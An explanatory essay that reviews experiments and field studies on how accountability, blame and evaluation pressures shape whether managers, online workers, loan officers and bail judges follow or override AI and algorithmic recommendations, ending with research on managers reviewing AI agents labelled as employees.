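A manager who must justify disagreeing with an AI may find it easier to agree, especially if the person asking also sets her bonus. But she may worry that agreeing too often will make her look unable to decide for herself. Two experiments with money at stake suggest that both concerns are justified. In a laboratory experiment, managers paid people less for overriding an AI. In a paid online job, workers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see how often they did so, and their work got worse.

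### Lower bonuses for overriding the AI

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam began with anecdotes about managers who press their staff to follow an algorithm but still blame them if the decision turns out badly. In *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines*, a 2024 seminar abstract from Cambridge Judge Business School, Kremer argues that people under such a manager follow the algorithm too often because they use it to protect themselves from blame as well as to make better decisions.

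The researchers tested this with a simple diagnostic task. Decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI model but also had knowledge of their own that could justify a different decision. A manager then set their bonus. According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers could see all the recommendations in some versions of the experiment and only one or none in others.

Managers paid lower bonuses to people who overrode the AI, even when the override led to a better outcome. This is surprising because managers based the bonuses on outcomes, according to Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025). A good outcome seems to have given some protection, since Gaskell reports in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that the penalty was especially likely when the decision ended badly. None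 of these accounts gives the size of the penalty, so it is unclear how much larger it was for a failed override than for a successful one. Decision-makers responded by underusing their own knowledge.

In the earlier model of blame, the insurance manager lost something by overriding the software only if the hire went badly. Following the software gives her an expected loss of 4. If she also faced a penalty of 5 for every successful override, she would do better to follow the software even if she were certain that her own applicant was better. She would then have no reason to read the files.

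The managers studied by Kremer and colleagues penalised overrides even though they knew that overrides tended to be in their own interest. This casts doubt on the researchers' advice, quoted by Gaskell, to train managers to understand the limits of AI and to recognise the value of human judgement. Training could help managers who wrongly believe that the AI is always better, but these managers did not seem to believe that. The researchers also recommend clear guidelines on when staff may override the AI, which might help more because staff who follow the guidelines can cite them to justify an override.

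A system's designers could also give people fewer recommendations to override. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which a recommendation changes both what the decision-maker believes and how much a mistake matters to her. As a result, she follows the recommendation too often. One proposed solution is to withhold recommendations when the algorithm is least certain of the right decision. If the insurer's software gave no ranking for unusual applicants, the manager could use her own knowledge without being punished by her director for overriding a recommendation.

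Following a machine can also protect people after they have caused harm. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Managers in the forecasting experiment by Aschauer and colleagues did not seem to count on such protection from an AI. They may have underestimated it, or it may be weaker for someone who has missed a sales target than for someone who has harmed another person.

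### Workers who followed the AI less when HR could see it

The second experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), used a real job. Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort images into categories. They earned $10 for about half an hour and knew that 30 per cent of them would be invited to repeat the job for $20. They also knew that an HR specialist would review their anonymous records to help decide whom to invite.

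In each of 50 rounds, a worker saw a blurred image and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. An AI then recommended a category. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep the first or switch to the AI's, but could not choose a third. Workers knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time and that it sometimes misclassified images that people find easy. Because workers answered before seeing the recommendation, Almog could count how often they switched to the AI's answer.

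Almog randomly assigned workers to three conditions, which differed in what they knew about the HR specialist's information:

- In the private condition, the specialist would see only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- In the public condition, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In the public condition with information, the specialist would see the same two figures. Workers also learned that Almog had assured the specialist that all candidates had passed a careful screening and had a good record on Upwork.

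Every worker read that the specialist would judge only who was likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task, again with AI advice. A worker who fully believed this had no reason to avoid the AI. The table combines the two public conditions, which had very similar results.

| Average per worker | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
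| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time taken for the first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |

Over 50 images, workers in the public conditions made about two fewer switches and got one or two more final answers wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, and they were similar for men and women and for workers with little or much experience on Upwork.

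Workers in the public conditions did not offset the loss by getting more first answers right. They took about two seconds longer over these answers, though the statistical evidence for this is weak, and their accuracy hardly changed. They also did not become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, as the recommendations they rejected to protect their image were no worse than a random selection. When Almog cancelled 14 per cent of the private group's switches at random, that group's gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers gained in the public conditions.

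Workers underused the AI mostly for reasons other than concern about the HR specialist. Someone who always took the AI's answer would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. The private group's accuracy was 5.9 percentage points below that and the public groups' was 8.6 points below, so visibility accounts for about a third of the public groups' shortfall. Overconfidence may explain much of the rest, as it does in other research that Almog cites.

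Almog argues that the effect is probably larger in ordinary workplaces, where evaluators consider more than accuracy and a worker's tasks may change. But the experiment drew workers' attention to their use of AI by telling them that the specialist would see it. They could reasonably have inferred from this that their use of AI would matter to the specialist, whatever the instructions said. Employees whose software logs their use of AI without announcing it may think about it much less.

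### What the workers feared

Almog expected the reassurance about workers' records to reduce the effect of being watched, but it did not. Compared with the private condition, switching was 4.0 percentage points lower without the reassurance and 4.6 points lower with it. This small difference could easily be chance. Some workers said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using less AI. Workers were also not told how the specialist felt about AI. Telling them that the specialist considered switching a sign of good judgement might have been more effective.

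Workers in the public conditions met some of Tetlock's requirements for helpful accountability. They knew in advance that the specialist would evaluate them, and they did not know the specialist's opinion of AI. Yet they did not make better decisions. They may have guessed that opinion and acted on the guess, much as people do when they know what their audience thinks. Or thinking harder may not help much with a blurred image.

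To find out what workers feared, Almog offered to leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles and let them choose its final sentence. That sentence could say that they worked hard, were skilled at such tasks or had confidence in their own judgement. Workers in the public conditions also learned that the feedback would show whether they had used AI more or less than average. The choice mattered to workers because future employers would see the feedback.

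Asked to pick one of three sentences, 11.9 per cent of workers in the private group chose the one about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8 per cent in the public groups. The share choosing effort fell from 57.3 per cent in the private group to 48.7 per cent in the public groups, and the share choosing skill fell from 30.8 to about 25.5 per cent. Workers therefore seem to have feared that heavy use of AI would make them look unsure of themselves. Those in the public groups had read a reminder that heavy reliance might concern employers, which may have made them worry more, but they were not told which sentence to pick. In a later questionnaire, workers rated confidence in their judgement as the least important signal to employers in general but the most important for work with AI.

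The feedback never revealed anyone's use of AI. The university's ethics committee was concerned that this disclosure could harm workers, so Almog asked those in the public groups whether they wanted the information included. About 30 per cent objected, and Almog left it out for everyone.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation in which overriding an algorithm signals ability. Low-skill workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while high-skill workers have better information and should sometimes override it. If superiors know this, an override suggests skill, so low-skill workers have a reason to override in order to look high-skill. Almog's counting method could create this impression, because a worker whose first answers are poor disagrees with the AI more often and so has more opportunities to switch.

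Almog's feedback experiment only partly supports this explanation, because workers who feared exposure became less keen to advertise their skill. They may have thought that the accuracy figure already showed their skill, or that an employer would not distinguish skill from confidence in one's judgement.

### Workers in the evaluator's place

Almog then asked 93 of the rehired workers from the public conditions to do the HR specialist's job. Each scored 20 real profiles of other rehired workers from 0 to 100, based on the workers' accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog later paired each evaluator with one of these workers, and those the evaluator had ranked highly were more likely to be chosen. The evaluator earned $0.25 for every correct answer the partner gave in the second session, and so had a financial reason to favour accurate workers.

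Evaluators scored a profile about 1 point higher for each extra percentage point of accuracy and 0.36 points lower for each extra percentage point of switching. On average, they deducted slightly more for three switches than for one wrong answer. With these weights, a worker who was right 80 per cent of the time and switched on 10 per cent of images would score slightly higher than one who was right 90 per cent of the time and switched on 40 per cent.

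Workers who feared a penalty for using AI were thus willing to impose one on others. The penalty could have been rational. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably gave better first answers, which could help predict future performance. But both workers would have the AI again in the next session, so such a large penalty is harder to justify.

Almog describes the effect of such a penalty with a simple rule. When the AI disagrees, a worker should switch if

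p ≤ κ − λ

where p is the worker's confidence in the first answer, κ is the AI's chance of being right and λ is the penalty for relying on AI, measured in units of accuracy. Without a penalty, workers should switch whenever they are less than 85 per cent sure. If they expected the penalty that the evaluators applied (0.36), they should switch only when they are less than 49 per cent sure. A worker who was 60 per cent sure would then keep the first answer, even though the AI was more likely to be right.

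### Why evaluators punish opposite choices

The two experiments differed in the default choice. In the laboratory, the AI made a recommendation and the decision-maker chose whether to continue with it, so an override looked like a departure. Almog's workers gave their own answer first, so switching looked like admitting they had been wrong. The insurance company could produce either effect with the same HR software. If the manager starts from the software's ranking, her director will notice when she departs from it, whereas if she has to submit her own choice before seeing the ranking, the director will notice when she changes her mind.

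Expectations of a worker can also depend on her experience. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, published in *Organization Science*, found that the most experienced workers were best able to complement an algorithmic tool but rejected its advice. The study suggests that they felt more accountable for any unintended consequences of accepting that advice. People expect a novice to follow the tool, but an expert may have to explain why she did not know better, so she could face a larger penalty for following the same recommendation.

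The evaluators also had different information. The HR specialist would know each worker's accuracy over 50 images and would only have to judge how much of the credit belonged to the AI. A manager who judges a single decision has much less evidence, because a good outcome may be luck, and the AI's recommendation is an easy standard of comparison. But this difference cannot fully explain the lower bonuses in the laboratory, because the managers knew that overrides tended to benefit them.

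The evaluators' purposes also differed. The managers in Kremer and colleagues' study were rewarding a decision already made, and after a bad outcome they had a reason to look for someone to blame. The specialist was helping to choose whom to hire again, which makes competence more important than blame. A company may make both kinds of judgement at different times of the year. The insurance manager could lose part of her bonus in January for overriding the software, then miss a promotion in June because she seems to follow it too often.

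The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they cannot show which difference matters most. Researchers could isolate the effect of the default choice by repeating Almog's task and showing half the workers the AI's answer before they choose, so that those workers would not have to abandon an answer of their own. If those workers did not avoid the AI, the order of the steps would explain much of the difference in results.

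In both experiments, evaluators penalised people for how they had decided, on top of any reward or penalty for the result. An employer could prevent this by showing superiors only the results, as in Almog's private condition. But an employer in the European Union may need records of what its managers did with each recommendation to prove that the managers really review them. It could give those records only to an auditor who has no say over pay or promotion. Neither experiment tested such an arrangement, and it would work only if managers believed that the records stayed with the auditor.

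### Paying people for accuracy

An employer could also set pay by a formula instead of leaving it to a superior's discretion. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) compared three pay contracts in an experiment in which almost 1,500 participants estimated prices with advice from an algorithm. Some participants received fixed pay, some earned more if they performed better, and some competed in a tournament. Both kinds of performance pay led participants to spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm than fixed pay did.

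On average, competing in a tournament increased participants' reliance on the advice. It could have had the opposite effect, because nobody gets ahead if everyone receives good advice and copies it, so a participant who wants to win might deliberately depart from it.

Greiner and colleagues' findings contrast with those of a 1986 experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a simple statistical rule. Both studies gave people a reason to care about accuracy. But people who answer to another person may also want to impress them, and a pay formula does not reward looking clever. Participants in the 1986 experiment also had to apply the rule themselves, which takes more work than using an estimate supplied by an algorithm.

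Greiner and colleagues also found that participants used an algorithm's advice more when it was described as incorporating human expertise, especially if they were on fixed pay. When no money is at stake, people may be guided more by how they feel about algorithms, while performance pay gives them a reason to ignore how the algorithm is described.

Performance pay suits price estimates because the right answer is available and each person makes many estimates. It would be much harder to use for the insurance manager, who appoints a team leader only once every few years. Her bonus would depend on one appointment, and a superior would probably have to interpret the result, which would bring back the discretion that a formula is meant to remove.

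### Conforming to an AI

People may hesitate to disagree with an AI even when no superior is judging them. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, tested this in four studies with 1,445 online workers. The set-up was inspired by research on social conformity, in which people give wrong answers to easy questions because everyone around them has done so, but it replaced the group with an AI.

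The workers classified images that were easy enough to get right every time without help, yet a substantial percentage followed the AI when it recommended a wrong answer. Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of the effect to normative pressure, the sense that one ought to agree. They measured it by asking workers how uncomfortable they felt about disagreeing with the AI. They argue that workers feel this pressure when an organisation treats the AI as legitimate.

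Discomfort explained only part of the conformity, and its source is unclear from the answers. Some workers may have assumed that whoever set the task wanted them to agree with the AI, or would refuse to pay for answers that differed. They would then have been responding to an employer's judgement rather than deferring to the AI. Online workers have reason to be cautious in this way because they depend on the goodwill of people they never meet.

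The workers in Almog's study did a similar task but made the opposite mistake, rejecting good recommendations instead of accepting bad ones. They had a specific person to impress, and the blurred images left room for disagreement. A company's staff could make both mistakes, following the AI's obvious errors to avoid trouble and rejecting its useful advice to look independent. The company's overall adherence rate might still seem reasonable.

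Workers in Liel and Zalmanson's studies conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large impact on real life. This resembles the St. Gallen finding that managers who felt highly responsible for a marketing decision were less willing to accept an algorithm's recommendation. Employers could cheaply try showing workers whom their decisions affect. For example, a worker who checks medical images could learn what happens to a patient after a wrong classification.

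### Defending decisions that employees did not make

Employees who cannot override an AI may still have to justify its decisions. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports on several years of research into this problem in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Employees rarely passed on an AI's output unchanged. They reinterpreted, reshaped or hid it to protect their credibility, depending largely on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince.

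Between 2019 and 2025, the researchers followed loan officers at a large German bank where an AI system approved or rejected every loan. The officers could not change a decision, but they had to explain it to the customer. The system gave them a few bullet points, which often made no sense by the standards of their profession. For example, it could list an "unstable financial situation" for a customer who had a steady income and no open loans.

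The loan officers would have damaged their standing as experts by admitting that they did not understand a rejection, so many hid the AI's role. They gave customers reasons that a banker might have given before the system arrived, such as a weak credit history or stricter income requirements because of inflation, which were not necessarily the reasons for the AI's decision. Unlike Almog's workers, who could protect their image by following the AI less, the loan officers could only change what they said about it.

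Recruiters at a global consumer goods company behaved differently from the bank's employees. Between 2018 and 2022 they enthusiastically adopted an AI tool that predicted applicants' suitability from patterns in the personality and performance of past employees. The two companies differed in their tools, their staff and the people employees had to convince, so the comparison cannot establish why their employees behaved differently. But it does show that employees do not always try to distance themselves from an AI whose output they have to explain.

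Hiding the AI did not work well for the bank. Customers often left confused because the officer's explanation did not fit their finances, and several noticed the officer's uncertainty when they asked further questions. Some moved to a competitor. An invented reason can also harm customers who believe it. A customer told that her income is too low may spend a year trying to raise it before reapplying, even though the system rejected her for something else. She would also find it hard to contest the real reason, which European data protection law may entitle her to do when a decision is fully automated.

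The bank may also miss errors in its own system. A loan officer who sees "unstable financial situation" beside a steady income has found a possible error worth investigating. If the officer replaces that explanation with a more plausible one, the customer cannot point out the error, and the bank may never hear of it unless the officer reports it separately. The bank could ask officers to flag explanations they do not understand, but officers would need to know that doing so would not count against them.

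## Bail judges under public scrutiny

Unlike the German bank's loan officers, who had to defend decisions they could not change, American bail judges can reject any recommendation. But they answer for the result by name, and in some places voters can remove them. A bail judge decides, often within minutes, whether someone awaiting trial can go home or must first post money. Court records include both the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision. They also show mistaken releases much more clearly than unnecessary detentions, because everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even if he would have caused no trouble at home, nobody could prove it, so judges get little blame for being too harsh.

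### Adding a recommendation to a prediction

Employers and courts usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes people's decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, and Albright (2025) used this separation to study about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Kentucky's algorithm was a checklist of 12 questions. For example, a defendant received 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. A court officer described each case to the judge by telephone and could mention the risk level but not the points.

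From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change how risk was calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The cut-off was a policy choice, and the same predictions could have supported a much stricter one. About 90 per cent of cases fell below 14 points, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent of cases. To preserve that rate, legislators would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points.

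Albright compares two theories of how the law might have affected judges. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. If it also reduces the blame for a lenient mistake, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

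probability of misconduct × blame for misconduct > probability of detention × cost of detention

Misconduct means missing a court date or being rearrested, and all losses are losses to the judge. Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and that the judge's blame for it would be 50. Money bail has a 60 per cent chance of keeping him in jail, which would be a loss to her of 10. Her expected blame for leniency is 0.20 × 50 = 10 and her expected loss from setting money bail is 0.60 × 10 = 6, so she sets it. If the recommendation halves her blame, her expected blame falls to 5 and she releases him, even though her opinion of him has not changed.

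### How much did the recommendation change?

After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. This was an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31 per cent. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

This comparison covers defendants with very different records, so Albright also looked at those just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 receives a lenient recommendation. That person is also labelled "moderate" instead of "high" and is less likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in leniency before the law from the gap after it.

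| Lead in the rate of release without money bail | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Highest moderate scores over lowest high scores | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Highest low scores over lowest moderate scores | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The gap at the cut-off for the recommendation grew by 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants with 14 points, judges released only 16 per cent without money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 40 per cent relative to that rate.

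Part of the increase could instead have come from judges hearing the risk labels for the first time, because the law also required them to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. The second row of the table helps to measure this, because defendants on both sides of the boundary between low and moderate risk received the same recommendation. The gap there was already about 80 per cent as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had been using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent.

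The lower end of that range depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure, which is uncertain because the data cover less than three months before the law. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same calculation would allow for no effect. But a second check supports Albright's conclusion. Judges hardly needed a label to see that defendants charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors were low risk, yet release without money bail rose for this group by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

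### Who takes the blame for a lenient decision?

The Kentucky results count against the theory that recommendations matter only as predictions. They fit the theory that recommendations protect judges from blame, but nobody measured how much blame a judge expected or received. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man was given low bail, contrary to the risk assessment, and later killed someone.

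Judges may also have changed their decisions for other reasons. Some may have thought it right to follow the recommendation of an elected legislature, even if nobody would criticise them for ignoring it. Having to give a reason for an override could also have had a small effect. The abstract on the website of the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works as an economist, is worded more cautiously than the 2025 paper. It attributes the results to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which covers more than blame. Comparing judges who were about to face voters with judges about to retire would help show whether blame mattered, because protection from it should matter more to the first group.

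The law had a much smaller effect on the number of people in jail than on bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only four percentage points after the law, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. One likely reason for the smaller effect on jail is that some defendants who no longer had to post money would have managed to pay it. Judges also continued to override the recommendation in many cases.

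A recommendation can have a large effect on a judge's choice in borderline cases without greatly changing how many people a court detains. This may help to explain why *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that decision aids have had modest or no effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Judges before an election

Kentucky's recommendations gave judges an excuse for leniency. A recommendation to detain someone discourages leniency, because a judge who ignores it will look worse if the defendant reoffends. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined how judges facing a competitive partisan election respond to such recommendations.

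The study covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017 and 38 were not. Angelova and colleagues compared how the two groups' decisions changed from quarter to quarter, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a citywide rise in crime. The two groups heard similar cases, with the algorithm recommending detention in 20 per cent of each group's hearings. Over the whole period, both groups released about two-thirds of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining.

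Just before the election, the judges who faced voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. The researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

The evidence that judges changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the change did no good. If the election led judges to detain an extra 10 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, that would be only 2 per cent of all defendants. Even if four in ten of them would have missed court or reoffended, overall misconduct would fall by just 0.8 percentage points. The 17 judges heard fewer than 900 cases per quarter on average, too few to detect such a small change reliably. The quick return to normal is better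 evidence that the change did no good, because judges who had found the recommendations better than their own judgement would have had a reason to keep following them.

The judges may also have become harsher rather than more willing to trust the algorithm. Chin's *Measuring the Impact of Elections on Judge Behavior* found that Pennsylvania magistrates in competitive primaries dismissed 16.2 per cent fewer misdemeanour cases in the run-up to the vote. If elections make judges harsher in general, their decisions will match more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain people, even if they ignore the algorithm.

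Either explanation fits the earlier research on accountability to an audience with known views. A judge knows that if she releases a man who then commits a violent crime, voters would prefer that she had detained him. Knowing before she decides that they may judge her gives her a reason to avoid that kind of mistake, rather than to assess risk more accurately.

### Judges who improve on the algorithm

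Overriding an algorithm less often improves decisions only if the overrides avoided would have been mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the quality of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain them, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

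A simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more of the riskier defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared misconduct among those 80 with the expected misconduct among the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred to release more people would match the algorithm's performance.

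Some of the 80 people with the lowest scores would have been in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so judges see similar defendants, and lenient judges release people whom others detain. The researchers looked at how misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed as judges released more of them, and extrapolated to a judge who released them all.

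On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The version of the study that Angelova and colleagues published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 has the same division between judges.

The better judges were hard to identify. Their demographics, political affiliations and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They released defendants at similar rates, and overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court therefore could not have identified them by counting overrides. In the hiring study, by contrast, managers who made more exceptions tended to hire people who left sooner.

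The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the information in the original risk score. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so the other information they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that the extra information mostly made their decisions less consistent. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors that predicted misconduct.

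In a survey about money bail, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay. They also more often made treatment or counselling a condition of release, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail.

After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest point in a chart published by NBER. The better judges showed no such drop. The weaker judges may have overestimated how common such crimes are, or they may have become more afraid of being blamed for one. Their extra caution did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people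 they released.

### Would managers respond in the same way?

The finding most likely to apply to companies is that blame can affect whether people follow a recommendation even when they learn nothing new about the case. In hiring and dismissal, as in bail, one kind of error is easier to see than the other, because nobody sees how the people a company rejected or dismissed would have performed. The difference is smaller in store pricing, where a manager can see unsold stock if a price was too high and empty shelves if it was too low.

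How well a recommendation protects people from blame may depend on who has endorsed it. A Kentucky judge could point to the state legislature, while the managers who kept correcting a bad AI forecast in the experiment by Aschauer and colleagues could have pointed only to the system itself. If this explains the difference between the two studies, which neither tested, the insurance manager would get little protection from software that her department is trying out, and much more once the board has made following it company policy.

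Voters also learn less about a judge's decisions than a director can learn about a manager's. Most voters never hear about an ordinary bail hearing, and they learn of a judge's decision mainly when something goes wrong. A director can read the files, ask for reasons and check decisions that turned out well, so she can reward careful review in a way that voters cannot. But if she asks questions only after a bad hire, she gives her managers much the same incentive as an election gives judges.

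The algorithms in these courts were simple, which limits what companies can learn from them about newer systems. The city's scores added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, yet predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The report to the judge listed every factor, so a judge could easily see that the score left out a defendant's mental health, for example. A manager may find it much harder to tell which information in an applicant's CV and interview transcript affected a language model's recommendation.

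The share of managers who can improve on an AI system may therefore be higher or lower than 10 per cent. A large employer could estimate the share by assigning applications to recruiters at random and following up the people they hire. This would not work for the insurance manager, who appoints too few team leaders for anyone to distinguish skill from luck.

The bail studies do not show how rank affects adherence, because none of them compared junior and senior judges making the same decision. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a 2024 study by David Hausman, gives some evidence about officials below the rank of judge. It found that officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were far more likely than bail judges to follow recommendations to detain people, but overrode recommendations to release them well over half the time. When the agency removed the release recommendations, the release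 rate fell by half, although Albright notes that the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time.

The officers' low rank might explain why they so readily followed recommendations to detain people, but they also differed from judges in working for an enforcement agency, dealing with different people and having different legal duties. Their supervisors also kept following the system after the change, which is slight evidence against rank as the explanation.

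## Managers reviewing the work of AI agents listed as employees

The systems that advise bail judges and immigration officers are generally regarded as software, but some companies now introduce AI agents to their managers as colleagues. An AI agent is a program that can carry out several steps of a task on its own. These companies give the agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart, though a human manager still signs off its work.

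*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI agent called Heath Ledger in a company's finance department. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts a memo recommending that the company approve, reject or hold each payment. It can request missing documents and schedule routine invoices, and it has monthly performance reviews, but it cannot release money until a manager approves. Only its formal role makes it an "AI employee", and the same technology could be used as an ordinary tool.

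The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that Emma Wiles of Boston University became interested in the practice at a conference where two HR executives said that treating agents like real employees increased productivity and put their companies on the cutting edge. She and three researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

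These figures are shares of managers, although Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports the second as 23 per cent of firms. The share of firms could be much lower, because a fifth of the managers worked at firms with more than 10,000 employees, where the practice is more common.

### Three descriptions of the same author

Wiles and colleagues suspected that listing an AI agent as an employee would affect how carefully managers check its work. A manager may see a mistake in a budget as her own if she drafted it with a tool, but as the employee's if an employee drafted it. Wiles told HRD in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people who started calling their spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake.

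About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Everyone had 20 minutes to check up to five documents, in which the researchers had planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three descriptions of the author:

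- An AI tool that the manager had used to draft the documents.
- An AI employee called ALEX-3, who reported directly to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- A human employee called Alex, who also reported to the manager and appeared on the chart.

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that a manager caught (recall) with the share of her flags that marked real errors (precision):

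F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a manager catches four of ten errors and wrongly flags one correct passage, her recall is 0.40, her precision is 0.80 and her F1 score is 0.53. Flagging every line would give her perfect recall but low precision.

The researchers then asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents as well. When nothing was at stake, 97 per cent of the AI tool group said yes, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under these terms, 46 per cent of the AI tool group said yes. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents between themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system.

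Across all 813 managers, describing the author as an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers' average F1 score was about 0.48 whichever description they read. Even when the author was described as a tool, managers caught only 41 per cent of the errors.

### Where the label mattered

The label did make a difference among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows their results, calculated from the published averages for the AI tool group and the estimated effects of the other two descriptions.

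| Managers at firms that list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Requested further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | 0% |

When these managers believed that an AI employee had written the documents, their F1 score fell by 7 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. Requests for further review rose by 22 points, or about 44 per cent. The managers assigned 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They treated ALEX-3 differently from the human Alex, so the word "employee" alone cannot explain the change. Wiles and colleagues argue that managers take the label seriously only where the company has made it official.

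Asking for review was usually the correct choice, because most managers had caught fewer than half the errors. The rise in requests still looks like passing the work on, and Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described it that way to Fortune. The published estimates imply that the share of managers who chose correctly, given how many errors they had caught, rose from about 51 to 68 per cent. This does not prove that they knew how many errors they had missed, because more requests would have raised this share even if managers had made them at random.

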